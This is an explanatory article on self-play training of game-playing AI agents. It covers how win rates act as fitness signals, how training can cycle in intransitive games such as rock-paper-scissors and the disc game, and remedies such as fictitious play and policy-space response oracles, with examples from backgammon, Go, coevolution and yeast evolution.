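# Selection pressure and fitness signals in self-play training of AI agents

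## How self-play works and what its win rate measures

In self-play, an AI agent trains with copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents or partners. The rules of the game determine the result, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that behaviour that led to good results becomes more common. This requires no expert games or written description of good play. Arthur Samuel used self-play in his 1959 checkers program. Others have since applied it to backgammon, Go (AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case), poker, video games and, recently, language models.

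The *fitness signal* is the number that training uses to choose which behaviour to reinforce or which agent to keep. In self-play, this is usually the win rate against the opponents that training currently supplies. The win rate is relative to those opponents, which change whenever the agent does.

### Two backgammon programs

Backgammon is a race between two players who move checkers around a board by rolling dice. A player can hit a lone opposing checker and send it back to the start. The first player to take all his checkers off the board wins, and the win counts double (a "gammon") if the loser has not yet taken any off.

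In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimates from a board position how the game will end. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes its training. The network plays both sides. After each throw it scores every position that the side on move could legally reach, and the side takes the one with the best score. The learning rule then compares the estimate for the new position with the estimate for the one before, and changes the network's weights w to shrink the gap:

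w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the estimate at move t, α is a small learning rate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back into the game the correction reaches. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Only this final correction adds information from outside the network's own estimates.

Training started from random weights, so both sides moved at random at first, and games took hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board still played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie,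 a former world champion. Tournament players dropped an opening move they had favoured for thirty years because TD-Gammon's analysis rated another one higher.

How much of this came from the learning rule? Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tried to find out by throwing the rule away. They took a similar network, with 3,980 weights all set to zero, and called it the champion. A challenger was the same network with a little random noise in its weights. The two played two pairs of games, and within a pair they used the same dice and swapped sides, which removed some of the luck. If the challenger won at least three of the four games, the champion moved a twentieth of the way towards it:

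champion := 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

It can take hundreds of games to tell which of two nearly equal backgammon players is better. In the first version of the experiment, a winning challenger replaced the champion outright, and the networks improved quickly but then became mediocre because lucky novices kept replacing the champion. Moving the champion only 5% of the way toward a winning challenger preserves most of what the champion already does.

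Pollack and Blair tested the champion against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts and that played no part in the champion's training. The champion's win rate against it rose from zero to about 33% in 20,000 generations and then began to falter, even though challengers were succeeding more often than before. Pollack and Blair suspected that four-game contests were letting the weights drift, so they required challengers to win five games of six, and later seven of eight. By generation 100,000 the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, and their best players won about 45%. Only one of ten repeat runs on the same schedule produced a competitive player, but all ten runs did when they instead tightened the requirement each time the challengers' success rate passed 15%.

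They concluded that their networks had roughly matched Tesauro's of 1992, and that his learning method had therefore not been essential. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, disproved the claim of parity by putting his old networks through the same test, where the one with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56%. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. It is still surprising that a rule as simple as "copy a little of whoever beats you", starting from nothing, produced a network that won two games in five against a decent program. Tesauro's own replication did almost exactly as well (41%).

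Pollack and Blair's explanation depends on the game being played. They treat learning as a second game between a teacher, who looks for the student's weaknesses, and a student, who gains by avoiding correction. In self-play, nearly the same agent fills both roles, and the student can most easily avoid correction by narrowing the play until the teacher finds nothing to correct. In chess, it could aim for draws or always play in one style. Two players could also take turns losing on purpose. These behaviors don't require intent, because whatever avoids correction persists. Pollack and Blair call such arrangements "mediocre stable states" because neither side plays well or gains by changing.

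Backgammon makes them hard to sustain because it has no draws and the dice keep pushing play into positions that neither side chose. An early mistake also seldom settles the game, which makes it harder for the players to take turns losing on purpose and leaves something to learn from nearly every move. When Pollack and Blair's final network played against itself, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the two sides' checkers could still hit each other. Tesauro had already credited the dice with a similar benefit, warning that a system trained by self-play on a deterministic game might settle on "some horrible strategy" that gives consistent results only over the few positions it produces. This explanation is plausible, but Pollack and Blair offered it as a hypothesis and did not run the same hill climber on a game without dice.

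### The training loop

Most self-play systems since then have the same skeleton, with a memory added. In the framework of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, training, evaluation and the choice of opponents alternate. Spelled out for one agent, a round goes like this:

1. Play: the current agent plays a batch of games against its assigned opponents.
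2. Score: the rules turn each game into a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
3. Update: the learning algorithm changes the agent to raise that number.
4. Save: every so often a frozen copy of the agent, a *checkpoint*, goes into the *opponent pool*.
5. Choose: a sampling rule picks the next opponents, either the newest version or something from the pool.

TD-Gammon does not need the last two steps because it always plays against its current self. In systems with a pool, the designer has to choose settings for these steps. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes two settings, the number of training steps between saves and the probability of playing against the newest version. Saving less often gives the pool a wider range of skill and possibly of style.

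It is unclear whether training against old opponents helps. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared card-playing agents trained against their current selves with agents trained against earlier checkpoints, testing both against fixed scripted players. Training against the current self worked better, with a 43.5% win rate against the toughest script, compared with 40.6% for training against checkpoints. The paper attributes this to old checkpoints using up training games on mistakes the agent can already punish. *ShuttleArena* (2026) suggests the opposite. In its badminton simulations, later versions beat many of the earlier ones by wide margins after training switched from the newest opponents to a more varied mix. These results need not conflict, because the badminton agents were tested against their own predecessors, while the card players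 were tested against outside opponents.

### The win rate as an average over opponents

In symbols, the fitness of an agent π at time t is

F_t(π) = E[u(π, π′)], with the opponent π′ drawn from D_t

Here u(π, π′) is the expected result of π against π′, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and D_t is the distribution over opponents at time t. With a pool of ten checkpoints that meet the agent equally often, F is the average of ten expected scores. When the opponents change during training, the same value of F describes performance against a different set of opponents, so Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for the company's training toolkit, warns that reward may not track learning progress in adversarial games.

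An agent's win rate against an exact copy of itself gives no information about its skill. If both sides have equal chances under the rules, or the players swap sides, then u(π, π) = 1 − u(π, π), so u(π, π) = ½ however well the agent plays. Training opponents are usually similar versions of the agent, so its score stays near 50%, and the training curve is flat whether the agent is improving steadily or not at all.

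A win rate other than 50% can mislead too. In tic-tac-toe, *PyTAG* (2024) found that the share of wins dropped almost to zero as the agents got better, because competent players draw. In Tablut, an old board game with unequal sides, the attacker was winning about 65% of self-play games by the end of training. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) leaves open whether the rules favour the attacker or defence is harder to learn.

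Self-play keeps opponents evenly matched because agents learn fastest that way. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) uses the Elo model, in which the chance p of winning is a logistic function of the difference in skill. The slope of that curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so an opponent that the agent nearly always beats gives about a twenty-fifth as much push towards improvement as an equal one. Pollack and Blair saw the same pattern when they trained networks against fixed opponents from their earlier run. Learning against a weak opponent was quick and then tapered off, while learning against a strong one was very slow until the win rate approached 50%. A version that always faced its own current champion did better than all of these networks when tested on PUBEVAL.

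### Selection and gradients

A win rate can shape behaviour through *selection* or *gradient updates*. Selection compares whole agents and keeps the one that wins. A gradient update calculates which small change to each weight in a single agent would improve the objective, then makes that change.

The hill climber falls between the two. It tries random changes and moves a little towards those that win, so over many contests its steps should, on average, follow the gradient of its win rate against the champion. TD-Gammon calculates the gradient of its own estimates, not of the win rate, and uses it to adjust the weights so that earlier estimates move towards the next one. As Tesauro stresses, TD-Gammon's output is an estimate of the expected result, whereas the hill climber's output serves only to rank moves. TD-Gammon also gets a correction after every move, while the hill climber gets one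 yes-or-no result per contest, which may be part of why TD-Gammon learned more.

However, both methods learn about good play only from the results of games against current opponents, so D_t limits both. Using gradients instead of selection optimizes the same objective more efficiently.

### What the signal leaves unselected

Two agents that play identically in every position their current opponents bring about have equal fitness, even if they play differently everywhere else. Training therefore does not select between them, and an agent's behaviour in the unvisited positions is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. The agent may play much worse against a new opponent that steers the game into those positions.

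An agent can similarly lose its skill against abandoned strategies. When an old style drops out of D_t, weakness against it no longer lowers the win rate, and later updates can overwrite the defence. *ShuttleArena* notes that a badminton policy can be strong against recent opponents and still vulnerable to an older style. A pool of checkpoints restores the selection pressure, but only to the extent that the sampling rule picks the old style.

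When only the result counts, training doesn't select for margin of victory either. The hill climber's training treated a double loss like any other loss, which Pollack and Blair list among their player's weaknesses. TD-Gammon had separate outputs for ordinary wins and gammons, which handicapped it slightly on the PUBEVAL test, where a gammon earned nothing extra. Designers can include the margin in the reward, but then they must decide how much a bigger win is worth. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) avoids that decision by rewarding each outcome according to its rank among recent self-play outcomes. This reward is also relative, so the same winning margin earns a different amount as the agents' usual results change.

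### Best responses, equilibria and three kinds of progress

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. An agent that trained for long enough against a frozen D_t would ideally arrive at the best response to it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both choose each move with probability one third. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against it than against equilibrium play.

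A game is *transitive* if, whenever agent A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. An example is a game where each player names a number up to 100 and the higher number wins. In such a game, a version that beats its predecessor is better overall. Rock-paper-scissors is intransitive, and training on an intransitive game can *cycle*, with each version beating the last while overall strength stays the same.

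So "the new version is better" needs a list of opponents before it means anything. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a thesis on artificial evolution, distinguishes three kinds of progress by comparing new agents with their ancestors against three different sets of opponents:

- *Local progress* is improvement against current opponents. Example: a challenger scores reliably better against the reigning backgammon champion than a copy of that champion would.
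- *Historical progress* is improvement against all opponents met so far. Example: a new champion scores better than its ancestors did against the whole series of past champions.
- *Global progress* is improvement against all possible opponents, including those never met. Example: a new champion would score better than its ancestors against every backgammon strategy there is.

Selection acts directly only on local progress. Keeping old opponents in the pool can turn historical progress into local progress, because agents then still compete against them. No such method exists for global progress, because it would require opponents that nobody has found yet. Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress either. Miconi reports a proof by Sevan Ficici that when "better" means a higher average score, an agent can improve against everything seen so far while getting worse against the whole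 space of strategies. The guarantee does hold if success is defined as a Nash equilibrium, but the solution is then generally a random mixture of strategies rather than a single best player.

Published training curves often show an agent's win rate against its earlier versions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) measures progress by the newest network's results against stored earlier networks, and treats a nearly straight rising line as a sign of steady improvement. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the final agent for a boxing game wins over 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint. The same paper also tests a sumo agent against four people, who played five games each and won two of the 20 games in total.

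Such an outside test is an *external benchmark*, and it can only sample global progress. In 1995, Tesauro compared two ways to test a backgammon program. Playing it against a benchmark program for many thousands of games gives accurate statistics, but they are hard to translate into human terms. Human masters can explain what the tested program does wrong, but they seldom have time for more than a few dozen games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses a benchmark program, with separate matches against the chess engine Stockfish at a fixed amount of search. Each opening is played twice with colours reversed, much as Pollack and Blair replayed the same dice with the players' sides swapped.

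## Rock-paper-scissors and other small games: how training runs in circles

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player trains only against its own latest version. If that version always plays rock, training produces a version that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. The circle is obvious in a game this small, but it is much harder to spot among neural networks with thousands of weights, where no two versions look alike and a designer who sees each one beat the last will naturally take it for progress.

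### A ladder and a cycle in every game

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind prove that a large class of games can be split into a part where progress is possible and a part where it isn't. The class is symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. Write φ(v, w) for the result of agent v against agent w, measured as v's probability of winning minus one half. A positive number makes v the favourite, and swapping the players flips the sign. The theorem is that every such game has the form

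φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

Here f(v) is v's average result against all agents, which serves as its rating. The bracketed term is the *transitive* part of the result, determined by the difference between the two agents' ratings. The remainder, c, is the *cyclic* part. It averages to zero for each agent over all opponents, so an agent's cyclic gains against some opponents are balanced by losses against others.

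The ratings average to zero because every result counts as a plus for one agent and an equal minus for the other. The average of the bracket over all opponents w is therefore f(v). But f(v) is also, by definition, the average of φ(v, w) over those opponents, so c must average to zero.

For example, suppose agent A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If each agent scores zero against itself, the ratings are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

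| Pair | Result φ | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B against C | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| A against C | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In the last column, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the full game, A still beats C because the gap in their ratings is larger than the cyclic part. A game with a cyclic part therefore has a loop of winners only when that part is larger than the difference in ratings.

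The split also depends on which agents are included in the average and how much weight each one gets, so the same game could look more cyclic among one set of neural networks than among another. Few games are entirely cyclic or entirely free of cycles, and in real games the balance seems to shift with skill, in a pattern researchers have likened to a spinning top.

In a purely transitive game, any change that raises f(v) improves the agent's results against every opponent, so the choice of opponent doesn't affect the direction of learning. In a purely cyclic game, f is zero for every agent, and an agent that improves against one opponent must get worse against another.

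### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the purely cyclic case with the *disc game*. Each agent is a point in the plane with two coordinates, v = (v1, v2), and the payoff is

φ(v, w) = v1·w2 − v2·w1

If all agents lie on a circle around the origin with squared radius 0.2, the payoff equals 0.2 times the sine of the angle from v anticlockwise to w. Each agent beats everyone on the half of the circle ahead of it anticlockwise and loses to everyone on the other half. Its highest chance of winning is 70%, against the opponent a quarter turn ahead, and no agent is better than any other overall.

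Self-play looks for the small change in v that most improves its result against a frozen copy of itself. The gradient of φ(v, w) with respect to v is (w2, −w1). With w equal to v, this becomes (v2, −v1), and its product with the agent's own position is

v1·v2 − v2·v1 = 0

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the agent's position and points clockwise along the circle. A straight step in that direction would take the agent slightly off the circle, so we assume that each update pulls it back on and turns it by 30 degrees. After k updates, the agent's payoff against the version it started from is 0.2·sin(30°·k).

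| Opponent: version from k updates ago | Win rate of the newest version |
|---|---|
| k = 1 | 60% |
| k = 2 | 67% |
| k = 3 | 70% |
| k = 4 | 67% |
| k = 5 | 60% |
| k = 6 | 50% |
| k = 7 | 40% |
| k = 8 | 33% |
| k = 9 | 30% |
| k = 10 | 33% |
| k = 11 | 40% |
| k = 12 | 50% (the same agent) |

Each version beats the five versions before it, including its immediate predecessor, which it beats 60% of the time. It ties with the sixth version back, loses to the seventh through the eleventh, and is identical to the twelfth. Versions 0, 4 and 8 form a rock-paper-scissors cycle: version 4 beats version 0, version 8 beats version 4, and version 0 beats version 8, each 67% of the time.

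A designer who tests every new version against the previous five would see an average win rate of 65% throughout training. Against the previous eleven, the average would be exactly 50%. Testing against one fixed opponent from outside the training run wouldn't settle whether the agent is improving either. If that opponent is also on the circle, the agent's win rate against it rises and falls between about 70% and 30%, so the result depends on when the designer runs the test.

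Smaller steps don't fix the problem. With one-degree steps, each version beats its predecessor only 50.3% of the time and a full turn takes 360 updates, so a designer would have to keep checkpoints for much longer to notice the cycle.

The one agent that no other can beat is at the centre of the disc, where every payoff is zero. Every version on the circle has an opponent, also on the circle, that beats it 70% of the time. Self-play moves around the centre without getting any closer to it.

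### Answering the past

The oldest remedy is *fictitious play*, which George Brown described in 1951. Each new strategy is a best response to the average of all the opponent's past strategies, not just the latest one.

In this example of rock-paper-scissors, the record starts with one rock, and each new move is the best response to all the moves recorded so far. The first response is paper, which is also best against one rock and one paper, since it wins once and draws once. Against one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. If ties go to the move that has not just been played, the sequence continues with three scissors, three rocks, three papers and three more scissors. The record then holds fifteen moves: four rocks, five papers and six scissors. The latest move keeps cycling, but the proportions in the record drift towards one third each, which is the equilibrium.

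The product of fictitious play is therefore the whole record of strategies, and deploying only the newest one would give a player that always plays scissors. The same holds in the disc game. Its payoff is linear, so facing a random member of a group gives the same expected result as facing one agent at the group's average position. The average position of the twelve versions is the centre, so a player who picks one of them at random before every game will tie with any opponent on average, even though plain self-play produced all twelve and each alone is easy to beat.

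Fictitious play gives every past strategy the same weight, including those that have turned out to be useless. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the weights open:

1. Play every agent in the pool against every other one and enter the results in a *payoff table*.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture of opponents.
3. Train a new agent against that mixture, so that it approximates a best response.
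4. Add the new agent to the pool and start again.

With equal weights in step 2, this is fictitious play. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues call *response to the Nash* uses the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, a mixture that no agent in the pool beats on average. If the pool contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper alone, because paper beats rock, so the next agent is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third, and no response can beat it on average. If one agent in the pool beats all the others, the mixture is that agent alone, and the method becomes self-play against the best version so far. League training, which DeepMind later used for StarCraft II, also draws its training opponents from such a pool.

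Balduzzi and colleagues use geometry to explain why training new agents to beat the pool's Nash mixture makes progress when self-play doesn't. They treat each agent's results against the pool as the coordinates of a point. Blends of agents lie between these points, so the pool fills out a shape with agents at its corners, which they call a *gamescape*. Any blend of existing agents at best ties with the Nash mixture, so a new agent that beats the mixture can't be a blend of the old ones, and adding it makes the shape larger. They also prove that a pool whose shape contains another pool's shape does at least as well as that pool against any third one. Enlarging the shape therefore never makes a pool worse, while a single agent in a cyclic game has no comparable way to keep improving.

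This method stops too early. In the disc game, three agents spaced evenly around the circle already have the centre as their Nash mixture. Nothing beats the centre, so training has no signal left, even though agents farther out would better exploit a predictable opponent. If agents can move anywhere in a disc of squared radius 0.5, the largest for which the payoff still works as a probability, three agents at the rim would also tie with the inner three when both sides mix equally. But if an opponent always plays the same inner agent, the inner pool's counter wins 67% of the time, while the rim agent in the same direction as that counter wins 77%.

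### Training on strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *rectified Nash response* as a remedy for this. Each agent with positive weight in the Nash mixture trains separately, against only the members of the mixture that it beats or ties, so it gets better at what it already does well.

In the disc game, training agents against opponents they beat makes the pool's shape grow, while training them against opponents they lose to makes it shrink. This seems backwards, since a coach would normally work on a player's weaknesses, but it follows from the gradients. The gradient against any opponent w is w's position turned clockwise by 90 degrees. In a pool of three evenly spaced agents, each one beats the opponent 120 degrees ahead of it. The gradient against that opponent points 120 − 90 = 30 degrees away from the agent's own outward direction, so training pushes the agent outwards, where its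 wins are more decisive. Each agent loses to the opponent 120 degrees behind it, and the gradient against that opponent points 150 degrees away from outward, which is mostly inward. Training rock against paper makes it more like scissors, training paper against scissors makes it more like rock, and all three agents drift towards one another.

Whether growth is desirable depends on what the pool is for. No opponent can beat the agent at the centre, so the inward pull suits someone who wants a single safe player. The case for building on strengths depends on the pool staying together, so that other members cover each agent's weakness and the pool's owner can pick the right specialist against an opponent whose habits are known. The method can also go wrong if every agent has some narrow trick that works against only one opponent. It would then keep collecting tricks and produce a large pool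 of extreme specialists, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Colonel Blotto and Differentiable Lotto

They compared the methods on two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, two players each distribute ten coins over three areas at the same time. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The allocation (1, 5, 4) beats (5, 4, 1) because it wins the second and third areas. Similarly, (4, 1, 5) beats (1, 5, 4), and (5, 4, 1) beats (4, 1, 5). All three contain the same numbers in a different order, so none is stronger overall.

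Differentiable Lotto resembles Blotto, but its payoff is smooth, so a small change in strategy produces a small change in the result. Nine "customers" lie at random points in a square. Each player places several "servers" on the plane and divides one unit of weight among them, and customers go mostly to the nearest servers. The rules fix how widely each player must spread its servers. Because the payoff is smooth, the agents could learn by following its gradient directly, while the Blotto agents needed a reinforcement learning algorithm.

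The experiments covered 1,000 Blotto games and 500 Lotto games. Every method got the same number of calls to the training procedure. To compare two methods, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the expected result when each method's final pool of agents played its best mixture against the other pool. Rectified Nash response came first in both games across a wide range of call limits. Fictitious play and response to the Nash did about equally well, and self-play came last.

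However, the comparison included only the final agent from self-play, and a pool facing a single agent can put all its weight on whichever member beats it. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every version that self-play had produced, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, it did slightly better than both fictitious play and response to the Nash.

They call this surprising but don't explain it. A plausible reason is that self-play in Blotto keeps moving through different allocations, which together make a decent pool, much like the twelve versions in the disc game. If so, much of self-play's poor performance came from discarding the old versions, and less from training against the newest opponent.

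The comparison favours the methods that use payoff tables in two ways. The budget excludes the computation needed to fill in the table, which grows with the square of the pool's size, though the pools here were small. The score also measures pools, which these methods are designed to build. A separate limitation is that the score only ranks the methods against each other. Blotto with ten coins and three areas has 66 possible allocations, so it would have been feasible to calculate an exact equilibrium and measure each pool's distance from it.

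### Number games: when the score and the skill part ways

In games like Go, nobody can write down an agent's true strength, so it is hard to tell how far a win rate misrepresents it. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, avoided this problem by inventing games in which each player is a number, or a short list of numbers, that directly shows its true strength, with higher being better. The games come from work on *coevolution*, in which populations evolve by competing with each other and selection keeps the winners.

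In the simplest game a player is one number x, and it beats any opponent with a smaller one. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) gives the fitness that the players experience as a count over a sample of μ opponents:

perceived fitness of x = (number of sampled opponents smaller than x) / μ

The external measure is x itself. A player whose number is 40 has a perceived fitness of 3/5 against opponents with 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60. If everyone's number later rises by 30, the player has 70, but its perceived fitness is still 3/5. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) adds that perceived fitness usually over- or underestimates the external measure, and that the gap changes during a run.

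*Co-evolutionary Design II*, a university lecture by Noble, describes two populations of 25 players that evolved against each other. Each player had a number from 0 to 100 and met 15 opponents from the other population. Both populations reached the maximum. Small changes to this set-up then produced three different failures.

**Loss of gradient.** Suppose one population has numbers between 60 and 70 and the other between 20 and 30. The stronger population wins every game, so a player with 70 does no better than one with 60, and a player with 30 does no better than one with 20. Because all players within a population are equally fit, selection has no effect and the numbers change only through random mutation. Noble reports that this happened periodically when each player met only one opponent instead of 15.

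Small samples aren't the only cause. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes how a winning adaptation can spread through one population before the other has found an answer to it. Everyone within a population then gets the same results, so both populations drift. Cartlidge's remedy, "reduced virulence", gives the highest fitness to players that win moderately often rather than every time. This preserves some beatable opponents for the other side to learn from. The name comes from parasites, which can do worse if they kill their hosts too quickly. In his experiments, the method countered the problem in both simple and complex tasks. The problem is less likely when an agent plays its own latest copy, because neither side can get far ahead of the other.

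**Focusing.** Each player now has several numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher value on the number where the two differ most. A specialist with (9, 2, 2) beats a generalist with (5, 5, 5), although its total is 13 and the generalist's is 15, because they differ by four on the first number and by only three on the others. Once specialists of this type have taken over, a newcomer with (4, 8, 2) can beat them on the second number, where the gap is six. The population then shifts to the second number and gives up much of the first. In Noble's account, with ten numbers per player, populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and no real generalists evolved.

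**Relativism.** Here the number on which the two players are *most similar* decides. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example with two numbers per player:

- (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), because they are closer on the first number and 0 is more than −1.
- (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), because they are closer on the second number and 2 is more than 1.
- (2, 1) beats (0, 0), because they are closer on the second number and 1 is more than 0.

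These wins can take a population from (0, 0) to (2, 1), then to (−1, 2), and back to (0, 0). On the last two steps the total falls from 3 to 1 and then to 0, even though each new player beats the one it replaces. Noble notes that selection in this game could push true quality down, so that perceived and external fitness moved in opposite directions.

### Intransitive games without circles

Funes and Pujals prove that an intransitive game does not always send training round in circles. They study a hill climber that mutates a pair of numbers to a random nearby point and keeps the mutant whenever it beats the original. If the average of all the winning steps is not zero, the climber moves in the direction of that average at a steady speed.

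In the two-number relativism game, the number that changes less decides whether a step wins. Half of the winning steps raise both numbers. The other half raise one number a little and lower the other by more. These bad steps partly cancel out, since some lower the first number and some the second. Averaged over all directions, the good steps outweigh the bad ones by more than two to one, so the climber moves up on both numbers and the chance that an early version could still beat it shrinks towards zero.

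Noble's populations did much worse in a game with the same rule. They had ten numbers per player instead of two, which may explain part of the difference. A mutant that changes all ten wins if it improves on the one that changes least, whatever happens to the other nine, so selection for higher numbers is probably far weaker. His numbers also had an upper limit, and Funes and Pujals show that with such a limit the hill climber approaches the best possible point but never settles there, because the set of winning mutations shrinks as the climber gets closer.

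In some games, the climber fails to improve. If the winning steps cancel exactly, it wanders at random. Choosing the winner of a tournament among many mutants doesn't help, and neither does accepting only mutants that beat several earlier versions. Funes and Pujals point out that exact cancellation should be rare, since the slightest imbalance gives the climber a direction. In a "deceiving" game, the average winning step leads to a region that loses to the starting point, so later versions become almost certain to lose to early ones. A tournament does help here, because with many mutants the chosen steps concentrate in the largest winning region and no longer average out into a losing one.

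*A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, by Bader-Natal and Pollack, describes a way to tell these outcomes apart when true strength isn't visible. The method compares the newest population with the oldest one still in memory by testing both against all the opponents in memory. Unlike most earlier methods, it keeps whole populations and not only the best player of each generation. In number games and rock-paper-scissors, the resulting curves distinguished steady improvement from cycling and from loss of gradient. However, the result depends on how far back the memory goes, and the paper shows that the same run can look very different with two memory lengths. The disc game shows why, since the newest version beats the one from three updates ago 70% of the time and loses to the one from nine updates ago just as often.

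### A yeast lineage that lost to its ancestor

Biologists have the same difficulty with natural selection, which also favours whatever does better than its current competitors. They can rarely test a descendant against a distant ancestor, because the ancestor is extinct. Laboratory populations are an exception, since researchers can freeze samples and revive them later.

In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) took cells from a yeast population at the start of its evolution ("Early"), at generation 335 ("Intermediate") and at generation 1,000 ("Late"), and competed them in pairs. Intermediate was 3.8% fitter than Early, and Late was 1.2% fitter than Intermediate. Late would have been about 5% fitter than Early if these advantages added up, but it often lost to Early and won only when it made up a large enough share of the starting mixture.

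A virus that lives inside the yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter explains this result. In Early cells, the virus produces a toxin that kills other yeast. The virus also makes its host immune to the toxin. Intermediate cells had lost the toxin but were still immune, and Late cells had lost both. By then no competitor produced the toxin, so cells without immunity were at no disadvantage until the experimenters reintroduced Early cells. The starting mixture mattered because the toxin does more harm when more cells produce it.

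To test this, Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the Early cells and repeated the contest. Late was now 4.3% fitter than Early, whatever the starting mixture. Changes in Late's own genes had therefore made it fitter, but the loss of a defence had hidden the gain.

*Experimental Evolution*, Greig and Ono's commentary on the study, attributes the toxin's disappearance to its being worthless when all competitors are immune. That doesn't mean the yeast benefited from losing it. When Buskirk and colleagues put the Intermediate virus into virus-free Early cells, the cells were no fitter than ordinary Early cells, so giving up the toxin hadn't measurably helped the yeast. They argue that the mutant viruses spread because they outcompeted other viruses within the same cell. Selection was acting on both the virus and its host, and the changes that favoured the virus left the host vulnerable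 to the toxin its ancestors made.

The conditions for such a reversal may be fairly common. Of 142 populations with the same ancestor, about half had lost the toxin or produced a weaker one by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had lost both toxin and immunity. But Buskirk and colleagues traced the full loop in only one lineage. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* looked for the same kind of mismatch among other strains by comparing one strain's measured advantage over another with the advantage predicted from their results against a third. In several combinations, the measured advantage was around 20 percentage points higher or lower than predicted. Such a mismatch, like the cyclic part of a game, reverses the winner only if it is larger than the underlying difference in fitness.

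## Chess, Go and other real games: what tables of results and ratings reveal

Cycles also occur in games that people play seriously. DeepMind tested several versions of its Go program AlphaGo against one another and against Zen, another Go program. A version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which proposes moves, 70% of the time. The policy version beat Zen almost every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses this cycle to show that a single rating per program can predict the wrong winner. How much this matters for self-play depends on how common such cycles are and at what level of skill they occur.

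### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a shape when all the strategies for each game are stacked by strength. The width of the stack at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies at that level. Under this hypothesis, the stack is wide in the middle and narrow at the top and bottom.

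One argument starts from what keeps people playing a game. Practice has to make players better, so the game needs a strong transitive part. A game is also more interesting if different styles counter each other, which produces cycles among players of similar strength. As players improve, fewer styles remain good enough to compete, so the cycles become rarer. The weakest strategies are those that try to lose, and few of these lose to everyone.

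To measure the width at each level, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced *Nash clustering*, which starts from a payoff table:

1. Compute the Nash equilibrium of the table, the mixture that no agent in it beats on average.
2. Put every agent with a positive weight in that mixture into the first cluster.
3. Remove those agents and compute the equilibrium of the ones that remain. The agents in it form the second cluster.
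4. Repeat until no agents are left.

For example, a population might contain a champion who beats everyone, three middling players who beat each other in a cycle, and a novice who loses to everyone. The first equilibrium is the champion alone. With the champion removed, the next is an equal mixture of the three middling players, and removing them leaves only the novice. The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, so they form a small spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

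When both sides choose their best mixture of agents, each cluster does at least as well as any later one, because the earlier mixture was unbeatable even with the later agents still in the table. This holds only for clusters as wholes, so a member of a later cluster can still beat a particular member of an earlier one.

Real games have too many strategies to list. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 that behave differently. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore built about 1,000 agents per game from two standard search algorithms. They varied the amount of search to get different levels of strength, and the random seed to get different behaviour at the same level. To cover the lowest levels, they had some agents search for the moves that were worst for themselves.

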